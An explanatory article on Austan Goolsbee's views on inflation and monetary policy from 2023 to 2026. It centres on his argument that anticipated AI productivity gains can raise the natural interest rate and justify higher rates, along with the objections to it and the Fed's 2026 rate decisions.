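The Fed began raising rates in March 2022, when core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was nearly 5.5 percent. Many economists thought that only a deep recession would bring it back to the Fed's 2 percent target. During 2023 Goolsbee argued that the economy might instead follow a "golden path", in which inflation fell substantially without such a recession. He told Marketplace (2023) that this was possible but "not a guarantee".

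He set out his reasons that September in a speech, *The 2023 Economy* (Goolsbee, 2023). Christina Romer, his predecessor at the CEA, and David Romer had estimated how the economy usually responds to higher rates, and Goolsbee's staff had updated their estimate. It implied that inflation would start to fall only in 2024, after a large recession had begun. But inflation was already falling while employers were still hiring strongly.

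Goolsbee thought the usual pattern had failed partly because the pandemic had caused much of the inflation by disrupting supply. Research by Chad Syverson, his co-author on the lockdown study, showed that prices had risen most in industries where output had grown least. This fits a supply problem, since strong demand would have raised both prices and output. By 2023 supply chains were recovering and more people were working, so inflation could fall without job losses.

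His other reason was that people still expected inflation to return to normal in the long run. In the 1970s they had stopped believing this, and the high prices and wages they set in anticipation kept inflation going. Two Chicago Fed economists used a model that included such expectations to project inflation. They found that it would soon reach the target with only a modest slowdown and no further rate increases, though the margins of error were wide. Goolsbee worried that the Fed would cause an unnecessary recession if it waited for the job market to weaken.

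The forecast was about half right. In *Monetary Policy in this Unusual Time* (Goolsbee, 2024), a talk at Princeton, he called 2023 "a great year for the dual mandate" (the Fed's goals of high employment and stable prices). A Princeton summary of the talk describes the fall in inflation without a recession as virtually unprecedented. But inflation did not return to the Fed's 2 percent target. In February 2025 he said "I think we slayed that dragon", according to *Could AI exuberance overheat the economy?*, an account by the Stanford research institute SIEPR. By December he was pointing out that inflation had exceeded the target for four and a half years and had stopped improving.

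New tariffs may explain much of the later inflation, and he could hardly have included them in a 2023 forecast. He was right about the part most economists doubted. It is harder to say whether he was right about the causes, because either recovering supply or steady expectations would have produced the same result.

### Votes and a dissent

Goolsbee voted with the rest of the committee throughout 2023, including for that year's four rate increases. In 2025 he supported cuts in September and October but voted against a third on December 10. Bloomberg's *Fed Cuts Rates With Three Dissents, Projects One Cut in 2026* (2025) reported that the committee voted nine to three to lower the rate by a quarter point, to between 3.5 and 3.75 percent. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), Goolsbee and Jeffrey Schmid wanted no change, while Stephen Miran wanted a half-point cut.

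In his *Statement from Chicago Fed President Austan Goolsbee on FOMC Dissent* (2025), he said the committee should have waited for more information because recent official data were missing. He thought tariffs might have caused most of the inflation and that it might soon pass, but after the previous few years he did not want to assume so. He still expected rates to come down significantly in 2026. He thought the job market was cooling too slowly for waiting to be risky, and he attributed low hiring and firing to uncertainty. He didn't mention AI, which the Burning Glass researchers would suggest a year later as an explanation for weak white-collar hiring.

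### The Stanford speech on productivity

Goolsbee had taken up AI publicly in a speech at Stanford on February 28, 2025, a little over nine months before the dissent. His *Remarks on Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy* (2025) began with a development he called "weird and lovely". US labor productivity had grown faster since the end of 2022 than in the 11 years before the pandemic. It was now above its pre-pandemic trend, so the economy was doing more than catching up.

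He considered four possible explanations. People working from home might get more done. Workers who changed jobs during the pandemic might have found ones that suited them better. The number of new companies had jumped, and new companies might be more productive. Each of these would raise productivity only once. If working from home makes people 3 percent more productive, productivity growth speeds up during the switch and then returns to its old rate.

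The fourth explanation was AI and other new technology, in which case the gains could continue for years. Goolsbee drew on the economic historian Paul David's work on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, which spread through most industries and change how they work. Electricity first raised productivity in power generation, then in the industries that used the most power, and much later in other companies once they had reorganized around it. Computers similarly raised productivity first at the companies that made them, then at heavy users, and eventually at retailers such as Walmart, which used them to manage inventory.

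To see which explanation fitted best, Chicago Fed researchers ranked 63 industries by how much more each had contributed to productivity growth since the pandemic began than from 2008 to 2019. Goolsbee said seven or eight of the top ten, including internet publishing, e-commerce and computer system design, looked "tech or AI intensive". He argued that the other explanations would have produced gains across many industries, or in those where more people work from home.

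The ranking is weaker evidence than Goolsbee suggested. Computer system design and professional services, both in the top ten, are also fields where working from home is common, so the ranking is consistent with both the first explanation and the fourth. The later period also starts in 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, and includes the pandemic's sudden shift to buying and watching things online. Goolsbee said that most economists doubted the AI explanation because too few businesses were using it yet. SIEPR wrote that he had "settled on" AI as the answer, but in the text of the speech he said he didn't know whether it would become a general-purpose technology. He also said productivity data vary so much that it would take years to show statistically that the faster growth was more than temporary.

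He also warned that expectations of higher productivity could raise inflation before the gains arrived. Higher productivity is normally good news for a central bank because it lets wages and output grow without raising inflation. But companies might rush to invest in AI, and rising share prices might lead households to spend more, before the economy could produce more. The economy would then overheat, with spending exceeding what it could produce and pushing up inflation. Goolsbee did not estimate the size of this effect. By late 2026, according to Goldman's figures in Lichtenberg, annual US investment in AI hardware was $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP.

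## The argument that expected AI gains can raise interest rates, 2026

At the start of 2026 Goolsbee thought AI was doing less for the economy than many people believed. In a February speech to business economists, *42nd Annual NABE Economic Policy Conference* (2026), he credited most of the previous year's growth to consumers, whose spending had risen at similar rates across income groups. Fed staff estimated that data centers had added a little over 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2025, but much of the equipment came from abroad. After subtracting imports, the contribution was less than 0.2 points. He also thought other industries would have done better without the AI boom, because it was raising the prices of land, electricians and computer chips.

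Goolsbee still hoped for rate cuts in 2026, provided inflation came down. Core inflation had been about 3 percent in 2025. Prices of services other than housing had risen 3.3 percent, which he thought tariffs could hardly explain. The cuts never came. A war with Iran pushed up fuel prices, and inflation reached 3.8 percent in April, according to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Goolsbee Says Services Inflation May Point to Overheating* (2026). By then he had a new reason to worry about overheating.

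### Surprise gains and expected gains

On May 6, at the Milken Institute's conference in Los Angeles, Goolsbee warned against assuming that faster productivity growth allows lower interest rates. Bloomberg's *Fed’s Goolsbee Warns Against Front-Running Productivity Growth* (2026) reported his view that the right response "depends heavily" on whether people expect the growth. Unexpected gains lower companies' costs and bring inflation down, but if people expect the gains, they may spend the money too early, as he had warned in 2025. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) quotes him calling this "counting-the-chickens type of behavior".

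Two days later he quantified the argument at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford. The Chicago Fed published the details in September in *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026). The calculation depends on the natural rate of interest, or r*, the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps saving and investment in balance when the economy is neither overheated nor slack. Economists have to estimate r* because it cannot be observed directly.

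The other ingredient is the Taylor rule, a formula for setting the central bank's interest rate. With the weights that the Stanford economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, it reads:

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can produce without raising inflation. If r* is 1 percent, inflation is at its 2 percent target and the output gap is zero, the rule gives a policy rate of 3 percent. If inflation rises to 3 percent, the rate goes up to 4.5 percent. If instead r* rises to 1.5 percent and inflation stays at 2 percent, the rate goes up to 3.5 percent. Taylor treated r* as a constant, but Goolsbee's version of the rule lets it vary.

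The Chicago Fed economists used a simple New Keynesian model, a standard type in which wages and prices adjust slowly. Households work for companies and buy what they produce, and output is productivity multiplied by labor. The model has no machines or buildings, so households as a group cannot save. The economists calculated r* as the interest rate the same economy would have if wages and prices adjusted immediately. They then raised annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs combined, by one percentage point for ten years.

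In the first simulation, the extra growth keeps surprising people because they expect it to stop. Wages lag behind productivity, so companies' costs fall. Inflation drops and output rises above its sustainable level. The fall in inflation lowers the interest rate more than the rise in output raises it. The rule therefore implies a rate about 75 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower for as long as the surge lasts.

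In the second simulation, everyone knows about all ten years of extra growth from the start. Inflation falls about as much as before and the output gap is about the same, but the rule now implies a rate about 50 basis points higher, so nearly all of the 125-point difference between the two cases must come from r*. Households that expect to be richer want to spend some of that money now, but they can't all do so because the extra output doesn't exist yet. The natural rate has to rise until saving is attractive enough to keep spending in line with production. When the growth surprises people instead, they never expect it to continue, and r* stays where it was.

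A third simulation shows the harm from a delayed response. People again expect the whole surge, but the central bank leaves r* unchanged in its rule and reacts only when it sees inflation or an output gap.

| | Surprise | Fully expected | Fully expected, with r* ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Falls | Falls about as much | Rises at first |
| Output gap | Positive | About the same | Much larger |
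| Interest rate | About 75 basis points lower | About 50 basis points higher | Higher still |

A central bank that holds its interest rate too low at first lets household spending rise before production does. Inflation then rises, and the bank ends up with a higher rate than if it had raised it at once.

People are unlikely to be surprised by AI's gains every year for a decade, or to foresee them perfectly. If the effects simply add up, people would have to foresee about 60 percent of the extra growth before rates should rise at all. Goolsbee thought the economy was closer to perfect foresight, because surveys show that people expect AI to add roughly a percentage point a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

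According to a summary by the Hoover Institution (2026), Goolsbee later agreed that uncertainty about AI's effects might be a reason to wait and see. That is a sizable concession, since the model's main practical advice is to act early. But he also argued that people who expect a boom will spend in advance even if it never arrives. If so, the Fed would need to know how much people believe in AI and how far they act on that belief, more than whether they are right.

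### Waller's objections

Christopher Waller, one of the two Fed governors who had abstained from the vote on Goolsbee's appointment, was on the same panel. He thought that in practice people don't spend much more when they become wealthier, and suggested two changes to the model that might weaken its result.

The first was habit. People used to a certain standard of living may dislike sudden changes in spending, even increases, and so spend little of their future income early. The Chicago Fed economists added habit to the model with a strength of 0.7, within the usual range of estimates. Spending changed more smoothly, but the conclusion stayed the same.

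Waller also suggested including households that spend everything they earn and cannot borrow, so they can't spend future income however confident they are about it. Realistic estimates put them at about a third of consumers. The conclusion held with these households included, and also with both of Waller's changes together. The Chicago Fed economists explained that r* depends on the households that are able to save, and they found that the result held even when 99 percent of households could not.

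That last finding offers limited reassurance, because a tiny minority of savers can determine the interest rate for everybody in the model. This result comes from how such models work, not from measurements of how people respond to an AI boom. The replies also mainly argue that rates still go up when people expect the gains, while Waller's broader doubt was about the size of the effect. A small enough effect would hardly matter to the Fed.

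### Whether 2026 is more like 1995 or 1999

Goolsbee used the 1990s to illustrate both cases. In the middle of the decade, companies were becoming more productive as they adopted computers, but the official data didn't show it yet. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, inferred it from strong profits and from wages that were rising while unemployment and inflation fell. That combination would be hard to explain unless productivity was growing faster. He argued successfully against raising rates.

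By the late 1990s the data had confirmed Greenspan's guess, and investors were paying high prices for technology shares. Goolsbee thought people were by then spending in anticipation of further gains. The Fed raised rates six times in less than a year in 1999 and 2000, as his argument would imply. But this is imperfect evidence for the argument, because the first three increases only reversed cuts the Fed had made in 1998 during a financial crisis.

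Overheating had been a caveat in his 2025 Stanford speech, but it was now his main point. In *Remarks at the Hoover Institution Monetary Policy Conference 2026*, he also recalled having argued that the recent pickup in productivity looked related to technology or AI, but he left out the doubts he had expressed at the time.

Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in late May, drew the opposite lesson from the same decade. He compared AI to the computer boom under Greenspan and argued that it would let the economy grow quickly with low interest rates. According to the Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026), he reasons that AI increases what the economy can supply, which brings down costs and inflation.

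There is some evidence for that. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) found that producer prices rose more slowly in industries with unusually strong productivity growth than in others. But Goolsbee doesn't dispute that productivity gains lower costs once they arrive, and inflation falls in both of his main simulations. Cheaper products in one industry may also leave people with more money to spend elsewhere. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist who spoke at the Hoover conference, said the Fed determines inflation in the long run, so the real issue is how AI affects inflation-adjusted interest rates. He expected them to rise because higher rates would be needed to discourage people from spending future wealth now and to attract the savings that AI investment needs.

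Goolsbee repeated his warning on May 28 in remarks for a Bank of Japan conference, adding that other countries might have to raise rates too. He also said that a supply shock, such as the rise in oil prices, would make the problem worse. Saphir of Reuters noted that he didn't elaborate. Presumably he meant that an oil shock reduces what the economy can produce today without lowering people's expectations for the future, so the gap between the two grows.

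On September 16, the FOMC made its first rate change under Warsh, voting 12 to 0 to raise its rate to between 3.75 and 4 percent (Rogers 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). It was the first increase in three years. The committee left the rate there in October, although two members wanted another increase. Warsh told reporters that most of his colleagues did not think the economy was "running too hot" (Rainey 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*). He partly credited productivity growth for this.

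Goolsbee and Warsh no longer disagree about whether rates had to rise in 2026, but they still explain inflation differently. The difference could matter again if oil prices fall. The Fed might then have room to cut rates on Warsh's view, while Goolsbee's argument implies that rates should stay higher for as long as people are spending ahead of the gains from AI.

### Whether the gains have arrived

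US labor productivity has grown by about 2.5 percent a year since 2023, compared with 1.1 percent from 2011 to 2019. But in the St. Louis Fed paper *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) note that growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has stayed near its historical average even as investment in AI has soared. Both can be true because workers produce more per hour when they have more equipment, and TFP excludes that gain. Goolsbee's model has no equipment, so labor productivity and TFP are identical in it. The 2.5 percent figure therefore can't show that the productivity surge in his simulations has begun.

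*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists on the Fed Board's staff, concluded that AI's effect on productivity was still small and that the recent pickup probably came from things that happened before generative AI spread. Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, is also cautious. In the bank's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, he adapted the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers, writing that AI was visible everywhere except in the aggregate productivity figures.

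This evidence counts against the explanation Goolsbee favored in 2025 but fits his 2026 argument fairly well. Warsh would have the better case for low rates if AI had already produced large, unexpected gains. If most of the gains are still to come, the main risk is that people spend them before they arrive.

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan reach the same conclusion with a different model. In their model, companies must train workers and reorganize production before they can benefit from a new technology. This takes resources away from making goods, so measured TFP falls before it rises. The investment also adds to demand, and inflation rises at first. Goolsbee's model leaves out investment, so any overheating comes from households spending more.

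In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, a central bank that responds aggressively to this inflation reduces the short-run boom in output but hardly slows adoption of the technology. Bank lending is consistent with this. Since early 2023, banks' commitments to lend for investment have grown about 6 percent more for companies in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose by 40 basis points more. Higher rates may therefore do little harm to AI, but they probably do little to restrain AI investment either, in which case they would hurt other borrowers most.

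The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concluded in August that data centers were pushing rates up, but that weaker housing investment was offsetting the effect for the time being. Pressure on particular prices is easier to see. Fed governor Lisa Cook pointed to chips, software, construction labor, electricity and water, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). New capacity could relieve the pressure, but the Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* found that capacity had grown almost entirely in the industries that make computers, communications equipment and chips, which account for about 3 percent of US manufacturing output.

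### Data centers, stock wealth and inflation

During the autumn Goolsbee talked less about models and more about current prices. In early September he told Fortune (2026) that the economy was "inching toward dangers of overheat". Later that month he questioned the Fed's usual practice of ignoring inflation from supply shocks, because the shocks kept coming. He thought AI investment might be a clearer reason to raise rates because it adds to demand (ActionForex, *Goolsbee Challenges Fed's "Look Through" Playbook as AI Demand Adds Inflation Risk*, 2026). In October he warned that AI-driven price increases were spreading to unrelated parts of the economy (Hoffman and Goswami, *AI is an inflation problem, Fed's Goolsbee says*, 2026).

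On November 19 the AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public in a record offering. At a forum in Indiana that day, Goolsbee said people given "a trillion dollars of wealth" will spend it. Schneider (2026) reports in *Goolsbee says the Fed's job right now is to keep AI surge* that Goolsbee said data centers and spending out of future wealth could "easily overheat the economy". He also told reporters that inflation was "borderline disturbingly high" and that AI investment was indirectly raising the price of services, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*.

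The claim about wealth is harder to support. Economists commonly estimate that people spend 2 to 5 cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth. At that rate, an extra trillion dollars would add $20 billion to $50 billion to annual spending, less than 0.2 percent of GDP. AI has added far more than a trillion dollars to the value of shares, so the total effect could still be important. But in February Goolsbee had argued that consumer spending was broad-based and not driven only by the stock market gains of the wealthy. He noted that the bottom 90 percent of earners do about 75 percent of the spending, and most of them own few shares.

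Goolsbee had also been worried about services prices in February, before he blamed AI for any inflation. Tariffs and the war with Iran have raised inflation too, and nobody has worked out how much of it comes from AI. His case about data centers is stronger, because the prices of what they use have clearly risen. It is also consistent with his earlier point that their net contribution to growth was small. Imported chips add little to US output, but a data center still competes with other building projects for electricians and power.

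Goolsbee gives AI little credit for the stability of the job market. In February he said employment had been steady, and he again attributed low hiring and firing to uncertainty. Low job creation also reflected the immigration crackdown, which had reduced the supply of workers. In September he told Fortune that consumers, not data centers, were mainly keeping employment stable. Neither his February speech nor the Chicago Fed's account of his Hoover talk mentions AI safety or catastrophic risk.

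Inflation was still rising in the latest data, with prices in October 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier by the Fed's preferred measure, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Core inflation was 3.3 percent, the highest in three years. The policy rate was still between 3.75 and 4 percent, and investors expected a quarter-point increase at the meeting on December 8 and 9. Waller doubted Goolsbee's model but had said he could support a half-point increase. Goolsbee didn't rule out a large increase either, according to EconoTimes' *Chicago Fed's Goolsbee Says Large December Rate Hike Not Ruled Out* (2026).

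Goolsbee took part in these debates without a vote in 2026. He votes again in 2027, when the FOMC plans to decide on rates at seven of its eight meetings and devote the other to long-term economic trends and strategy.
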